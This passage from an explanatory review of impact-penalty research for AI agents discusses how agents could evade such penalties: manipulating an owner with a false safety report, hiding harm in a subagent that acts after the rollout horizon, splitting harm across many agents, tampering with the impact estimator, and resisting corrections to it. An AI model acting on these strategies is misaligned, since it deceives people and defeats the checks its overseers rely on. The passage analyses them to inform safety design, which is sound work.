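Krakovna doubted that penalizing human reactions would lead an agent to immobilize people, because immobilizing them would itself be a very large effect. The penalty might instead teach the agent not to influence people unduly. She saw the real conflict as between preventing offsetting and preventing manipulation. The stepwise comparison prevents offsetting but permits manipulation, while a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted prevents manipulation but permits offsetting.

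Her argument about immobilizing people works only if the baseline contains people who are free to move. In one of her examples it contains no one, because an asteroid would have killed everyone if the agent hadn't deflected it. Under the initial inaction baseline, everything people do after the deflection is a deviation, so the agent has a lasting reason to stop their activity.

Rollouts can partly prevent this kind of evasion, depending on whether the simulated people can respond to the agent's actions. Suppose an agent wants a wall gone. Pulling it down incurs a penalty of 5. The agent could instead send the owner a false report that the wall is unsafe. If the simulation holds the owner's behavior fixed, sending the report incurs no penalty. If the simulated owner can read the report and call a demolition firm, the agent receives the penalty of 5 when it sends the report. After that, the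 stepwise baseline includes the owner's later decisions in what happens by default, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with them.

This seems the best available combination, but the agent needs a good model of how people respond and will prefer actions that nobody notices. The absolute function also penalizes honest influence, as it did when traders opened shops along a cleared road.

### After the rollout ends

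If the penalty compares rollouts of fixed length, an agent can avoid being penalized for harm, without hiding anything, by delaying the harm until after the rollout ends. Suppose each comparison looks nine steps ahead, and the agent builds a subagent that stands idle for its first ten steps. When the agent switches it on, the subagent looks harmless because the rollout ends before it moves. From then on the agent takes the no-op, so the two simulated futures are identical and the penalty is zero when the subagent finally moves.

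A discounted sum over the whole future has no such date. It also removes part of the reason to wait, if the designer uses the same discount factor for reward and penalty. If a subagent's reward and its damage both arrive 100 steps later, both are multiplied by 0.006, so waiting doesn't make a plan worthwhile if it wasn't already.

An agent can still benefit from delaying damage if it can collect the reward earlier. Suppose a cheap coolant earns an extra reward of 0.1 now but will leak in 100 steps, causing permanent damage with a weighted penalty of 10. After discounting, the penalty today is 10 × 0.006, or 0.06, which is less than the reward, so the agent chooses the cheap coolant. Giving the penalty its own discount factor of 0.999 raises it to about 9. The agent would then reject the coolant, but calculating the penalty requires predicting much further ahead.

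### Many agents with a small impact each

Armstrong and Levinstein noted that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Both inaction baselines allow this, because each agent's baseline leaves out only that agent's actions.

Suppose 1,000 agents each draw one unit of water from a reservoir, and a town's supply fails if they draw more than 900. If any one of them had done nothing, the others would have drawn 999 units and the supply would have failed anyway. Compared with doing nothing, each agent therefore made no difference to the town, and its penalty covers only the unit of water it drew.

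Armstrong and Levinstein suggested making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. This would stop one AI from counting on another to complete a harmful plan. It does not help in the reservoir case, because an agent that ignores the others still correctly concludes that one unit of water is harmless. They called the idea a patch for a particular issue rather than a general assurance.

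Comparing the world with one in which none of the agents acted would add the failure to every agent's penalty. But if one agent held back, the supply would fail anyway and that agent would receive the full penalty, so it would have no reason to hold back.

The damage has to be divided so that abstaining reduces an agent's share. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Turner guessed that something like it might help to divide responsibility between an agent and the people around it. The reservoir agents are all alike, so each bears a thousandth of the damage. If the weighted damage is 500 and a unit of water earns its agent 0.1, each agent saves 0.5 by abstaining and loses only 0.1. The drawback is that somebody has to know which agents are drawing water and what would happen with every combination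 of them.

### Changing what does the measuring

In a real environment, the baseline and the deviation both have to be estimated, and most proposals use the agent's own model of the world to do this. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent then has an incentive to alter the model so that its plans appear to have little impact. They think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because reward tampering produces only the signal, whereas disabling the impact estimate leaves the agent free to pursue its goals in the world.

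Whether an agent gains by tampering with the module that estimates its impact depends on which estimate sets the penalty. Suppose a plan has a reward of 10, an impact of 15 and a penalty weight of 1. If the penalty is the module's output when the plan is carried out, the agent can first edit the module to output zero and score 10. If the agent uses its current module to judge the whole sequence, including the edit, the total is −5 and it leaves the module alone. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the estimator defined abstractly rather than as the output of "that box over there", which an AI can always modify.

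They also considered the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions shared the commitment. This didn't fully reassure them, because their penalty is something the AI calculates rather than a utility function over worlds, and they expected an agent to change that kind of goal if it could.

An agent that judges everything by the present estimator will also resist honest corrections to the estimator if, judged by the present one, the corrected version would lead to worse results. A separate, protected estimator is likely to be simpler than the model the agent plans with. Krakovna pointed out that an agent that isn't penalized for effects too intricate for the estimator to model has a reason to work through exactly those effects. To close this gap, someone other than the agent has to control the estimator and improve it as fast as the agent improves. In their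 2023 review, Naiff and Goel found very little work on this problem, although they considered it as important as the choice of baseline or deviation measure.
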